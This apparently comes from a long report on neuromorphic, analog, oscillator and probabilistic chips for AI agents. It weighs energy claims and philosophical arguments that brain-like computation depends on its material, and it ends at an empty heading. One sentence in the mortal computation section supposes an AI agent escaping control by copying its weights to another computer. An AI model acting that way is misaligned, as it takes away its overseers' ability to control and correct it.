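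Batching also makes sparsity harder for GPUs to exploit. A GPU serving one user could skip the weights for any input that is zero, but when it serves 32 users at once, it can skip them only if that input is zero for all 32. If 90% of inputs are zero, independently for each user, that happens for only 0.9³², or about 3%, of the inputs. Data centres therefore lose most of the memory savings from sparsity when they batch. An always-on agent with a single stream of input avoids this conflict, and is the application where event-driven chips make most sense.

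### Loihi 2, Hala Point and SpiNNaker2

Intel's Loihi 2 is a research chip with dedicated circuits for spiking neurons. In 2024 Intel built 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

| | Hala Point | Average per Loihi 2 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.15 billion | 1 million |
| Synapses | 128 billion | 111 million |
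| Neuromorphic cores | 140,544 | 122 |
| Maximum power | 2,600 watts | 2.3 watts |

Hala Point's most impressive figure is its memory bandwidth. Its cores can read 16 million gigabytes per second from their local memories, several thousand times what an H100 gets from its memory stacks, while using less than four times the power. GPUs also have fast on-chip memory, but it is too small to hold a large model's weights. Hala Point's capacity is limited too. At eight bits each, its 128 billion synapses amount to 128 gigabytes spread over 1,152 chips, while a single GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory.

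Intel reports 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on conventional neural networks, against 2.25 trillion 16-bit operations for a B200 at its peak. In the small print, Intel says it removed nine-tenths of the test network's connections and kept only 10% of its neurons active at a time, which left about 1% of the original operations. The input was random noise. Intel also gives a top speed of 20,000 trillion operations per second, but the machine can process only 380 trillion synapses per second, so the top speed must include skipped operations. The test is a fair demonstration of skipping operations, but with noise as input it can't show whether a useful model would still work after such heavy pruning.

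SpiNNaker2, the successor to Manchester's machine, simulates neurons in ordinary software rather than in fixed circuits, so users can program almost any kind of neuron. Each chip contains 152 small Arm processors, of the family found in phones, according to *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* (Peddie, 2026). The chip also has arithmetic accelerators for running conventional networks. Its maker in Dresden, which changed its name from SpiNNcloud to Sparxity in October 2026, reports that it has built 70,000 chips and deployed 12 racks. The company now sells the machine mainly as a way to skip unneeded work in AI models.

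Spiking models don't always run more efficiently on spiking chips. *Constructive community race* (2025) compares published runs of the same spiking model of a piece of cortex. The original SpiNNaker ran it in real time, using about 0.6 microjoules per synaptic event (one spike arriving at one synapse). An NVIDIA gaming GPU used 0.25 microjoules per event and ran only 5% slower. SpiNNaker's chips were made with a much older manufacturing process, with 130-nanometre features against the GPU's 12, so the comparison is weak evidence about the design itself, but it does show how much a neuromorphic project loses by staying on old manufacturing technology.

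### A billion neurons don't make an owl

Intel compares Hala Point's neuron capacity to an owl brain's. Kudithipudi and colleagues also track the field's progress by neuron count, from a single artificial neuron around 1960 to 5.2 billion for SpiNNaker2, but warn that neuron count is only one dimension of scale.

A neuron count is the number of units the hardware can hold, regardless of what they have learned. An owl hunts well because evolution and experience have shaped its connections, and nobody knows the weights that would make Hala Point hunt like one. The units are also far simpler than real neurons, which have branching inputs and synapses that change over time. They have fewer connections too. Hala Point has about 111 synapses per neuron, while the human brain has about 10,000, based on the round figures of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses that James Aimone of Sandia uses.

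The roundworm *C. elegans* finds food and avoids danger with 302 neurons. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes models of its nervous system that fit comfortably on one Loihi 2 chip. The simulations used orders of magnitude less energy than conventional ones, mainly because they finished sooner, which the paper attributes to the network's sparse connections and low activity. According to the paper, synapse density is likely to limit larger models, so a chip with room for a million neurons may run out of space for connections long before it holds that many.

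### Where theory predicts a saving

*A Theoretical Framework for Time, Space, and Energy Scaling of Neuromorphic Algorithms* (Aimone, 2025) gives the most careful account of what event-driven hardware can gain. It compares an ideal neuromorphic machine, with separate hardware for every neuron and connection, to an ideal conventional machine with many processors.

Running time depends on T₁, the total number of operations, and T∞, the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. A conventional machine with p processors takes about T₁/p + T∞. The neuromorphic machine performs all independent operations at once, so it takes about T∞. But a conventional machine with enough processors also gets close to T∞, so neuromorphic hardware has no built-in speed advantage.

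A neuromorphic machine needs room on its chips for the entire network, whereas an ordinary computer can run an enormous program on one processor by fetching it piece by piece from memory. This disadvantage is less severe for *recurrent* networks, which feed their outputs back as inputs and so use the same neurons again at every time step.

Aimone finds a real difference in energy use. A conventional machine uses energy for every operation on its schedule, while a neuromorphic machine uses it only for the neuron updates and spikes that occur. Semiconductor Engineering quotes the original 2025 version, in which energy scales with "the derivative of algorithm state", roughly how much the stored values change from one step to the next.

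Suppose a program simulates heat spreading through a metal plate at a million points for 100 time steps, and the number of points still changing halves at every step. A machine that updates every point at every step performs 100 million updates. An event-driven machine updates only the points that are still changing, so it performs a million updates, then half a million, then a quarter of a million, and so on, for a total of about two million, or one-fiftieth as many.

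Sandia Lab News (2026) describes an algorithm by Aimone and Brad Theilman that lets neuromorphic hardware solve partial differential equations, the mathematics behind fluid flow and mechanical structures. *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) reports that on Loihi 2 hardware, doubling the number of cores nearly halved the solution time, up to a point.

Aimone gives ordinary neural networks as an example of a poor fit. In a fully connected layer where a constant fraction of the synapses is active, energy use grows as fast on a neuromorphic chip as on a conventional one. Aimone suggests making the network sparser or switching to recurrent networks whose activity dies down, but considers it an open question whether such networks can perform competitively. An agent's waiting and watching resemble the plate settling down, but its decisions, if a standard language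 model makes them, are closer to the fully connected layer, because the model uses every weight for every token.

A conventional program can also keep a list of the points that are still changing and update only those, though this takes some bookkeeping, so the saving is not exclusive to neuromorphic chips. Existing neuromorphic chips are also far from ideal. Each core processes its neurons largely in turn, and Aimone estimates that sharing a core this way could slow the machine by a factor of up to the number of neurons per core, about 8,200 for Hala Point.

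### The argument for building at scale

Kudithipudi and colleagues want the field to build much larger neuromorphic systems before anyone has proved what they are good for. They cite the precedent of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Researchers had worked on similar networks for decades, and AlexNet succeeded once GPUs were fast enough to train it, using only two of them. The review suggests that spiking networks may likewise be held back by a lack of suitable hardware, and that a small machine could produce the breakthrough.

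The current lack of impressive spiking models is weak evidence against them, because researchers develop and test nearly all their ideas on GPUs, so the ideas that succeed are the ones GPUs run well. But the same reasoning could excuse any failed approach. Graphics also gave GPUs a mass market that paid for their development before AlexNet, and neuromorphic chips have no comparable market.

According to the review, neuromorphic computing has no theoretical result on an important problem comparable to Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers, which helped quantum computing attract billions of dollars. Neuromorphic programming tools are also immature and often tied to one chip. Conventional engineering could achieve the same optimisations, but the review predicts that copying evolution will be quicker.

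Gert Cauwenberghs, a coauthor, calls the growth of power-hungry AI "untenable" in UTSA's *Scaling up Neuromorphic Computing for More Efficient and Effective AI* (2025). But developers have sustained that growth for almost two years since, and could probably continue until about 2030. Neuromorphic chips may not be ready by then. Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, possibly neuromorphic, with the brain's 20 watts as the benchmark.

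### Richer neurons as a route to general intelligence

Live Science's *Novel Chinese computing architecture 'inspired by human brain' can lead to AGI* covers a 2024 paper in *Nature Computational Science* by researchers in China, who propose making each neuron more complex and hope this will eventually lead to artificial general intelligence. They call this adding "internal complexity", in contrast to the "external complexity" that developers of large models add with more neurons and layers.

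In one study, a small network of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons did as well as a much larger network of simpler ones. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which dates from 1952, describes how channels in a neuron's membrane open and close to produce a spike. It has four interacting variables, while the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one.

Rich neurons could save energy by reducing the number of connections. A fully connected layer of 1,000 neurons feeding 1,000 others needs a million weights. If one rich neuron could replace ten simple ones, 100 would feed 100 and the layer would need only 10,000 weights. Even if each rich neuron took ten times as much arithmetic, the chip would have a hundred times fewer weights to store and fetch, and storing and fetching weights uses most of the energy.

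Performing as well as a larger network is evidence of efficiency, but little evidence of general intelligence. Nobody has shown that the advantage persists at the size of a modern language model, or that rich neurons let a network do anything a larger ordinary network can't. The proposal is also more about network design than chip design, since a GPU can simulate Hodgkin–Huxley neurons too.

### Cheaper thinking or new abilities

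People arguing for neuromorphic hardware often move from claims about efficiency to claims about ability without making the shift clear. Of the five advantages Kudithipudi and colleagues list, two save energy: keeping memory beside the processor and sending sparse spikes. The other three are learning locally, predicting sensory signals, and working on several timescales at once. These are features of an algorithm, and though they seem more relevant to building an agent, a conventional computer can run the same algorithm, perhaps slowly and inefficiently.

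According to Aimone's theory, neuromorphic hardware can run any conventional neural network, and a conventional computer can simulate any neuromorphic one. In principle, therefore, no ability is out of reach for digital chips. Aimone writes that the useful question is whether neuromorphic hardware "should" do a task, since it always can.

A large enough energy saving can still make a device practical. Glasses with a few milliwatts to spare for computing can watch for events all day only if the watching uses very little power. An event-driven chip could do that and wake a larger conventional model when something happens, which fits Riaz's expectation that neuromorphic chips will work alongside GPUs rather than replace them. To replace the GPU for decision-making too, engineers would need large models that stay accurate with most of their activity at zero. Patel and Singh conclude in their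 2026 review that neuromorphic hardware isn't ready for production use with frontier models.

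## The case for computing with analog physics

Event-driven chips skip unnecessary arithmetic, but they do the remaining arithmetic digitally. Supporters of analog computing think digital arithmetic itself wastes energy. A single resistor multiplies two numbers whenever a current flows through it, without the transistor switching that Mead wanted to avoid.

The best-funded recent advocate is Naveen Rao, whose startup Unconventional AI is developing analog computers for AI. In *The 80-Year Bet*, Rao and Bornstein (2025) discuss why digital computing may be "the wrong substrate for AI", contrasting the brain's 20 watts with the 4% of American electricity that data centres use. Rao is pitching his own company, which raised $475 million at a $4.5 billion valuation in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture*. Bornstein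 works for one of the two firms that led the round. The energy comparison is also lopsided, because data centres serve many millions of people and a brain serves one. The brain's efficiency may also have causes other than analog computation.

### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

The most developed analog design uses *memristors*, circuit elements whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. They keep that resistance when the power is off, so they can serve as memory. In a *crossbar*, rows of wires cross columns of wires, and a memristor joins the two wires at each crossing.

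The chip first sets the conductance of every memristor, the inverse of its resistance, to represent one weight of a neural network. To run the network, it turns each input number into a voltage and applies it to a row. By Ohm's law, the current through each memristor is its conductance times the voltage, which is the multiplication. All the currents in a column flow into the same wire, where they add up by Kirchhoff's current law. The total current in column j is

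I_j = Σ G_ij V_i

where V_i is the voltage on row i and G_ij is the conductance at the crossing of row i and column j. Here is a two-by-two example, with conductances in microsiemens (microamps per volt):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.2 volts) | 10 | 20 |
| Row 2 (0.1 volts) | 30 | 40 |

Column 1 carries 10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5 microamps, and column 2 carries 20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 8 microamps. The grid does all four multiplications and both additions in the time the currents take to settle. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 would do a million multiplications in one such step. A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent each weight by two memristors and subtract one current from the other.

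The memristors in the example use 1.9 microwatts. If the reading takes 10 nanoseconds, each multiplication uses about 5 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule). In *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, Murmann (2021) finds that digital accelerators have trouble getting below 150 to 200 femtojoules for an 8-bit multiply-and-add, mostly because they repeatedly read and write small memories beside the arithmetic circuits. Murmann calculates that arrays mixing analog and digital circuits could do 4-bit arithmetic for less than 10 femtojoules per operation.

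A crossbar also removes the memory wall for weights, since they stay where the chip uses them. It helps less with an agent's context, because the KV cache grows with every token, and a chip that kept it in memristors would wear them out by constantly writing to them. A*STAR's *Greener crossbars for large language models* (2026) describes a design that combines one crossbar for dense storage with another for computing. In simulations with GPT-3 and Llama models, the design was as accurate as a GPU and used one-eighteenth of the energy of traditional crossbars. This figure doesn't measure how much energy the design would save compared with a GPU.

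### Converters, noise and drift

The rest of the computer is digital, so a crossbar needs converters at its edges, including an analog-to-digital converter for each column to turn its current back into a number. A taller column spreads the converter's overhead over more multiplications, but its sum is harder to read exactly.

Suppose a column has 1,000 rows, with 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights. Each product can be as large as 15 × 15 = 225, so the sum can reach 225,000, which takes 18 bits. A converter's energy typically doubles with each extra bit, according to *Energy Scaling Advantages of Resistive Memory Crossbar Based Computation*, so an 18-bit reading would take about 1,000 times as much energy as an 8-bit one. Designers therefore round the result. The sums cluster, which limits the damage from rounding. In Murmann's example of 256 random products that are each 0 or 1, the standard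 deviation of the total is only 8, so most totals fall between 112 and 144 and designers can concentrate the converter's precision on that range.

The devices are also unreliable. *利用物理特性实现存内计算* (Zheng and Valov, 2026), the Chinese translation of a commentary in *Science*, explains that two memristors with the same structure can respond differently to the same pulse, and that one memristor's response changes over many pulses. Its conductance may also drift after the chip sets it. If every conductance in the two-by-two example fell by 5%, the currents would fall to 4.75 and 7.6 microamps, and the chip could correct them by multiplying both by the same number, but no single correction would work if each conductance drifted by a different amount.

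Drift is a particular problem for continuous operation. If an agent runs for months on a drifting chip, its weights slowly change without any learning. Its operator would have to check and rewrite the weights from time to time, which takes energy and interrupts the agent's work.

### When analog is cheaper

The standard analysis of this trade-off is Rahul Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), which concludes that the most efficient computer combines analog and digital computation. Analog circuits are more efficient at low precision and digital circuits at high precision. The precision at which digital becomes more efficient depends on the task and the technology.

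The advantage disappears at high precision because of noise. An analog circuit represents an entire number with one voltage or current, which random thermal motion constantly disturbs. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of levels that must be told apart, so the noise has to be half as large. On a capacitor, the noise voltage is proportional to √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. Halving the noise therefore takes four times the capacitance, and charging it to the same voltage takes four times the energy. A digital circuit gets its extra bit by adding another wire, which only has to carry a 0 or a 1.

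For example, suppose an analog adder and a digital adder use the same energy at 8 bits. The analog adder's energy use quadruples with each added bit, while the digital adder's grows in proportion to the number of bits. At 4 bits, the analog adder uses 1/256 of its 8-bit energy and the digital adder uses half, so the analog adder uses 1/128 as much energy as the digital one. At 12 bits, the analog adder uses about 170 times as much. Real analog circuits save less than this at low precision because their wires and converters need a minimum amount of energy.

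Estimates of the precision at which digital computing becomes more efficient than analog are fairly consistent. Murmann puts it at about 8 bits for the multiply-and-add steps of neural networks. *Low-Power Analog Processing for Sensing Applications* recommends analog circuits for signal-to-noise ratios below about 40 decibels, or between 6 and 7 bits. In *Analog synthetic biology*, Sarpeshkar (2014) calculates that the crossover for addition in a yeast cell is at nearly 10 bits, where the sum would use almost the cell's entire power budget.

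Errors also build up in analog circuits because each stage passes its noise on to the next, whereas a digital stage restores its signal to a clean 0 or 1. Sarpeshkar's remedy is "collective analog" computation, in which several imprecise analog units exchange signals, somewhat like the carries between digits in ordinary addition. An experimental chip uses four such units, each precise to only 4 bits, to add 16-bit numbers. Sarpeshkar believes the brain works similarly, and that this is an underrated reason for its efficiency.

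Neural networks suit analog hardware better than most software does. According to Murmann, trained networks can work with four bits or fewer, while training tends to need at least 8-bit floating-point numbers. This favours analog chips for inference and digital chips for training. But low precision also reduces the energy that digital arithmetic uses. Murmann reports that when a network's weights and signals are single bits, digital chips with a similar layout come close to the energy efficiency of analog ones. Analog therefore has its best chance in a fairly narrow range, perhaps two to eight bits, where digital designers are also working.

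### A chip that uses its own drift

In July 2026, researchers led by Yang Yuchao at Peking University published a memristor chip that uses drift. It reconstructs the folded surfaces of a brain's grey and white matter as three-dimensional meshes. The chip starts from a simple surface and deforms it in many small steps, with a trained neural network determining how each point moves. The steps must be small enough to limit errors but large enough that the calculation doesn't take too long. A conventional program has to search for a suitable step size as it runs.

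The chip stores its weights in *phase-change* memristors, whose material switches between crystalline and disordered states. It uses the controlled drift of other memristors to set the step size, so it doesn't have to search for one. According to *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), one iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds. The design is 4 to 36 times as fast as the best earlier hardware for this kind of calculation and uses 12 to 25 times less power.

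The widely reported speed-up of 50 to 478 times is relative to NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020 that is two generations older than the B200, and the comparison combines hardware measurements with simulations. Zheng and Valov write that moving weights accounts for only about a quarter of the delay on conventional hardware. Eliminating that movement would make the task at most 1.3 times as fast, so nearly all of the speed-up must come from elsewhere, such as the automatic step size and a design specialized for a single task. A digital chip built for the same task might also beat an A100 easily.

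Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) overstates the result. The chip can finish a step within the tens of milliseconds in which the brain passes signals, but it doesn't think. Its low latency could still be useful for robots, which need to calculate physical changes quickly. Zheng and Valov ask whether the controlled drift will stay stable over a wider range of temperatures, and how much accumulated error the method can tolerate over long runs. An agent in continuous operation would need both stability and error tolerance.

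### Oscillators and Un-0

Unconventional AI wants to compute with *oscillators*, circuits that repeat a cycle at a steady rate. The company's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) compares them to metronomes on a shared table. Each metronome shakes the table slightly, and over time they come to swing in step or in opposite directions, depending on how they affect one another.

An oscillator's position in its cycle is its phase, θ. The company uses the Kuramoto model, in which the phase of oscillator i changes at the rate

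dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Here ω_i is the natural frequency of oscillator i, and K_ij is how strongly oscillator j acts on oscillator i. A positive K pulls the two phases together and a negative K pushes them apart.

Two oscillators can compute an angle without executing any instructions. If they pull on each other with equal strength K, and their natural frequencies differ by Δω, they settle at a phase difference φ for which sin φ = Δω / 2K. With Δω = 1 and K = 1, they settle 30 degrees apart. With K = 0.5 they settle 90 degrees apart, and with any weaker coupling they never settle. A large network can settle into many different patterns, and *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) reviews ways of using them to solve optimisation problems and to recall the stored memory closest to an input.

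Un-0, released in June 2026, uses the same process to generate images. Its oscillators start at random phases and evolve for a fixed time, while a separate set of oscillators steers them toward a class of image such as "volcano". A decoder then turns the final phases into a picture. Training sets the couplings and natural frequencies, which serve as weights.

On a standard set of 64-by-64-pixel images, Un-0 scored 6.74 on the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). Unconventional AI says this matches the scores of the leading conventional methods when they were first published, but acknowledges that Un-0 could do better for its number of parameters. The result is good evidence that a network of oscillators can learn a demanding task, which wasn't obvious beforehand.

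Unconventional AI simulated Un-0's oscillators entirely on ordinary hardware, according to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*. The Next Web reports that the company had not built a chip when it released the model, and that its goal of using a thousand times less energy was only a projection. The company writes that Un-0 "validates" the claim that AI can run more efficiently on physical hardware, but a simulation can't measure how much energy a future chip would use.

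A real chip will be harder to make than the simulation. A thousand oscillators that all influence one another need about a million couplings, each with its own circuit and manufacturing errors. Everything outside the oscillators, including the decoder and converters, will also use energy. If those parts used 5% of what a GPU uses, the whole system could use at best 20 times less energy than the GPU, rather than 1,000 times less, even if the oscillators used none.

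Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so its cost alone is a weak reason to switch to analog hardware. A chip that used no power but cost 50% more than an H100 would not pay for itself within five years. Rao told TechCrunch that "AI scaling is hard because of energy", and his case is much stronger where power is limited whatever its price, either because a data centre can't get a grid connection or because an agent runs on a battery.

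### Chips that compute with random bits

Noise limits the precision of a crossbar, but some companies want to use the noise to compute. Extropic makes chips from probabilistic bits, or *pbits*, which flip between 0 and 1 at random. Signals from neighbouring pbits make a 1 more or less likely. Such a chip is well suited to drawing random samples, which generative AI does constantly.

Extropic's latest chip, Z1, runs its transistors at very low voltages, which makes them noisy, and gives each pbit 16 adjustable connections. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) presents models for the chip that resemble transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and reports an energy saving of more than 100-fold over GPUs. The company describes the work as an investigation of how Z1 "could potentially be used", so the figure is better read as a projection than a measurement from a working system. Extropic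 also proposes pairing its chips with GPUs, which would still use energy for the large matrix multiplications.

Extropic gets ordinary numbers out of pbits by averaging many random readings. If a pbit has a 50% chance of being 1, the average of 100 independent readings has a typical error of 0.05, and halving that error to 0.025 takes 400 readings in total. Each extra bit of precision therefore takes four times the work, as it does in a noise-limited analog circuit. So pbits, too, are best suited to calculations that tolerate rough answers.

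Extropic and Normal Computing, the two best-known companies in this field, have yet to show that such chips can run a capable agent. Extropic (2026) announced in July that it had signed a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to expand production in the United States. This is a sign of political interest, not evidence of the chips' performance. Normal Computing announced in August 2025 that it had sent the design of its first chip, CN101, for manufacture.

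### Mortal computation

Engineers normally try to suppress the differences between analog devices. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton suggested training each chip to exploit its own quirks instead. In what he calls *mortal computation*, the learned weights work only on the chip on which they were trained, so the computation "dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). In an ordinary computer, software is separate from hardware, so the same weights run on any suitable machine.

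Giving up that separation could save a lot of energy. A chip no longer needs high voltages to force every transistor into a clean 0 or 1, and chips no longer have to be identical. But the chip needs a way to learn without an accurate model of its own circuits. *Backpropagation*, the method developers use to train nearly all current networks, works backwards through the calculation to find how much each weight contributed to an error, which requires knowing what the calculation was. Hinton proposed an alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, in which each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data, using only signals that pass through it in the normal direction.

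Hinton has since come to favour digital hardware. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he argues that digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, because thousands of copies of a model can study different data and then average their weight changes. A mortal chip can pass on its knowledge only by having another chip imitate its outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process". He adds that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.

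Developers of agents would lose a great deal if they couldn't copy a trained model from chip to chip, because copying spreads the expense of one training run over as many chips as they like. Training Llama 3 8B took as many operations as generating 45 trillion tokens with it. If every chip had to learn from scratch, a chip producing 100 tokens a second would have to run for 14,000 years before generating tokens had used as much computation as training. Training a chip to imitate one that is already trained should take far less. But even at one ten-thousandth of the original training, it would take as much computation as more than a year of constant output, and every chip would need it.

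The maker would also lose backups. If a digital agent's server fails, the operator can load its weights and saved notes onto another machine, but if a mortal agent's chip failed after a year of learning a customer's business, what it had learned would be lost. An operator also couldn't run one agent as 64 identical workers for an afternoon, as the Bun project did with Claude. Safety testing would be harder because every mortal chip would behave a little differently and need its own tests, whereas developers now test one set of weights and release copies of it. One possible benefit is that a mortal agent couldn't escape control by copying its weights to another computer.

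These losses come from relying on a chip's quirks, which analog computing doesn't require. A manufacturer can train a network digitally, keep the weights in a file and write them to any number of crossbars. The copies will contain small errors, but the file preserves the exact weights. The chips must be accurate enough to reproduce those weights, which gives up some of the energy saving, but this looks like the better choice for most commercial agents. Mortal chips make more sense for cheap devices with small, local jobs, such as a sensor that learns the normal sound of one machine and that nobody would mind retraining.

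Kleiner draws a much stronger conclusion, that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one. Kleiner assumes that a system can carry out a programmable computation only if it can perform the basic instructions that programs are built from. Some conscious animals presumably can't perform those instructions, so the computation behind their consciousness can't be a program. But by the same reasoning, a simple mechanical thermostat couldn't carry out the rule "if it is cold, turn on the heating", even though that rule is easy to program.

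## The case that only living or life-like material will do

Analog designers exploit a few physical properties of their circuits. Chirimuuta argues that evolution exploited the properties of living cells much more thoroughly, and that the brain's abilities therefore depend on its material.

### When a function can move to another material

A process is *medium-independent* if different materials can carry it out. In Morse code, for example, a sender can use flashes, beeps or marks in a notebook, because only the difference between short and long matters.

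Chirimuuta also takes resources into account. She calls a system's function *practically medium-independent* if engineers could implement a formal description of the system, such as a mathematical model, in a fundamentally different material with resources that people could realistically have. The description must also account for everything the system is known to do. If no description meets both conditions, the function is practically medium-dependent. By "fundamentally different" she means as different as inorganic materials, carbon-based organic ones and living cells are from one another.

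Most computers pass this test. For example, some mechanical analog computers use a metal disc to integrate, but a rigid plastic disc would also work. Chirimuuta expects quantum computers to fail the test because ordinary computers can't match their speed on some problems, so living things would not be the only things that fail.

A description of a brain must be detailed enough to capture the brain's abilities and simple enough to run on a computer, and it is hard to meet both conditions. Today's neural networks are simple enough to run, but they reproduce only a few of the abilities of the brain areas they model. A description of every molecule might capture all the abilities, but it would take too much computation to run. Chirimuuta argues from evolution that there is probably no description between these extremes that meets both conditions.

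### Why evolution would use every cheap property

The argument starts from the scarcity of energy and material. The human brain accounts for about 20% of the body's resting energy use. Larger nervous systems help animals survive, but neurons take a lot of energy and material to build and maintain, so evolution favoured brains that processed more information with the same resources.

The most efficient way to compute is to use the physical properties a material already has. Chirimuuta illustrates this with a person signalling with one arm. If the arm can only be up or down, its position conveys one bit, but if an observer can tell 16 angles apart, it conveys four. This is the intuition behind Sarpeshkar's comparison of analog and digital computing.

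The more a code relies on the peculiarities of one object, however, the harder it is to transfer to another. In *The case against medium independence* (2024), Chirimuuta imagines sending messages through the positions of sheep on a hillside. One method confines the sheep to paths with electric fences. Anything that fits on the paths could then replace the sheep, but somebody has to build and power the fences. The other method lets the sheep roam while sender and receiver gradually agree on what their natural movements mean. This takes fewer resources and conveys more, but the movements depend on the slope, the weather and how hungry the sheep are, so the code no longer works if goats replace the sheep.

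Digital computers use only two ranges of voltage, which represent 0 and 1. Keeping the transistors' other physical properties from interfering takes energy, for instance to run cooling fans. Chirimuuta concludes that any system whose function transfers easily to other materials must leave much of what its own material can do unused. She argues that a brain that wasteful could not have evolved, so the brain's function depends in practice on what it is made of. She claims only that a brain without this dependence would have been far less efficient, not that the actual brain is optimal.

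This is a plausible account of most of the brain, but evolution did protect some signals from small physical variations. Chirimuuta herself reports that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, and that neurons use spikes, which take more energy, where they need precise timing over long distances. A spike is all-or-nothing, so small variations in its voltage hardly matter, much as in a digital signal. Evolution seems to have favoured reliability where it was valuable enough to justify the extra energy.

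### The chemistry that spiking models leave out

When a spike reaches the end of a neuron, it usually causes the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that acts on the next cell. Neuromorphic chips imitate the spike but, like ordinary neural networks, leave out most of the chemistry. Chirimuuta considers this a serious omission, partly because the brain's learning depends on chemical processes that these models don't represent.

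She relies heavily on the philosopher Rosa Cao, whose *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) argues that the brain's metabolism and its information processing are inseparable. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Nitric oxide spreads through tissue without needing a synapse. Glial cells, long regarded only as support for neurons, also take part in this processing, and in fruit flies one type directly controls some behaviours.

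Cao challenges a familiar thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. If each chip does exactly what its neuron did, the person should carry on as before. Cao replies that a neuron's output includes the changes it makes to itself, because these alter how it responds later. As well as sending and receiving the right spikes, an exact replacement would have to detect and release the right molecules and remodel itself with experience, and each additional job rules out more materials.

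A digital computer could simulate the chemistry instead, but Cao points out that simulating even a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. If a computer needed a day to simulate one millisecond, it would run 86 million times slower than the cell, and a brain has a vast number of proteins interacting at once. This makes it impractical to build a human-like agent by simulating every molecule in a brain.

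Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists still disagree about how much of this detail they can leave out. According to *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), nobody has ruled out that neurotransmitters are themselves part of the brain's code. But Chirimuuta also cites a 2018 simulation of the visual cortex in which an extremely simplified version performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

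### The exact scope of the conclusion

Chirimuuta concludes that a digital machine can't feasibly achieve the full set of human abilities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's algorithms. She argues against people who expect ever larger neural networks to succeed because they will eventually match the complexity of what the brain does.

The conclusion also applies to neuromorphic chips, since most of them use the same silicon and model the same electrical signals. She thinks the only feasible route is synthetic biology, the engineering of living cells, though she calls the technical challenges unrealistic at present. She also mentions research on "active matter", material that isn't alive but has some of the useful properties of living tissue. Such material might make soft robots more efficient and adaptable without copying a brain in full. Engineers can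 also apply the brain's energy-saving principles to ordinary materials.

The conclusion does not rule out digital agents with the "alien" intelligence that Chirimuuta allows. The Bun project is not a counterexample to her argument, which gives no reason to expect such projects to fail.

Cao similarly limits her doubts to the whole collection of mental states in a normally functioning brain. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" that other materials will do for specific abilities under restricted conditions, and cites artificial networks for vision and hearing as relatively successful examples. An agent's work could depend largely on such abilities, though how well they combine is an open question.

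### Related arguments about energy and organisation

The philosopher Paul Thagard made an earlier argument based on energy in 2022. As Chirimuuta summarises it, human thought may be a kind of computation that any suitable computer could perform in theory, but doing so outside neurons may take too much energy to be possible in practice.

Thinking takes energy, and different materials use energy differently, but this rules out a material only if it would need too much energy for the job. A lamp, for example, needs electricity but shines equally well on coal or solar power. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how much energy a material would use.

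The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru propose a view they call *biological computationalism*. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they list three properties that distinguish the brain's computation from a digital computer's:

- It is hybrid. Discrete events such as spikes constantly interact with continuous quantities such as voltages and chemical concentrations.
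- Its scales are inseparable. A computer has a clean division between software and hardware, but in a brain a change to the ion channels also changes the computation.
- It is metabolically grounded. The limited energy supply affects what the brain can represent and how it learns.

They say that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate", which sounds like Chirimuuta's position, but they reject the idea that only biology will do. A machine made of another material could qualify if its computing had the same three properties. Their view therefore supports new kinds of analog hardware more than it supports living tissue. They accept that digital systems can become more capable, but doubt that more capability will produce a mind like ours.

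*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru haven't shown why consciousness would require these properties. They could be features of the way biology happens to produce it. A blog post, *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), asks why consciousness would need special hardware when motor control doesn't, a question it attributes to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. Animals control movement with nerves and muscles, but digital computers control walking robots. The same question is worth asking about agency.

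A stronger view, *biological naturalism*, holds that only the right kind of biological system can be conscious. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) explains that, on this view, AI running on computer chips will never be conscious. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* replies that a physical difference between a simulated process and a biological one doesn't by itself show that biology is necessary. The dispute matters for agent hardware only if an agent must be conscious to pursue goals, which the usual definitions in computer science don't require.

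### Whether the brain's computations depend on its material

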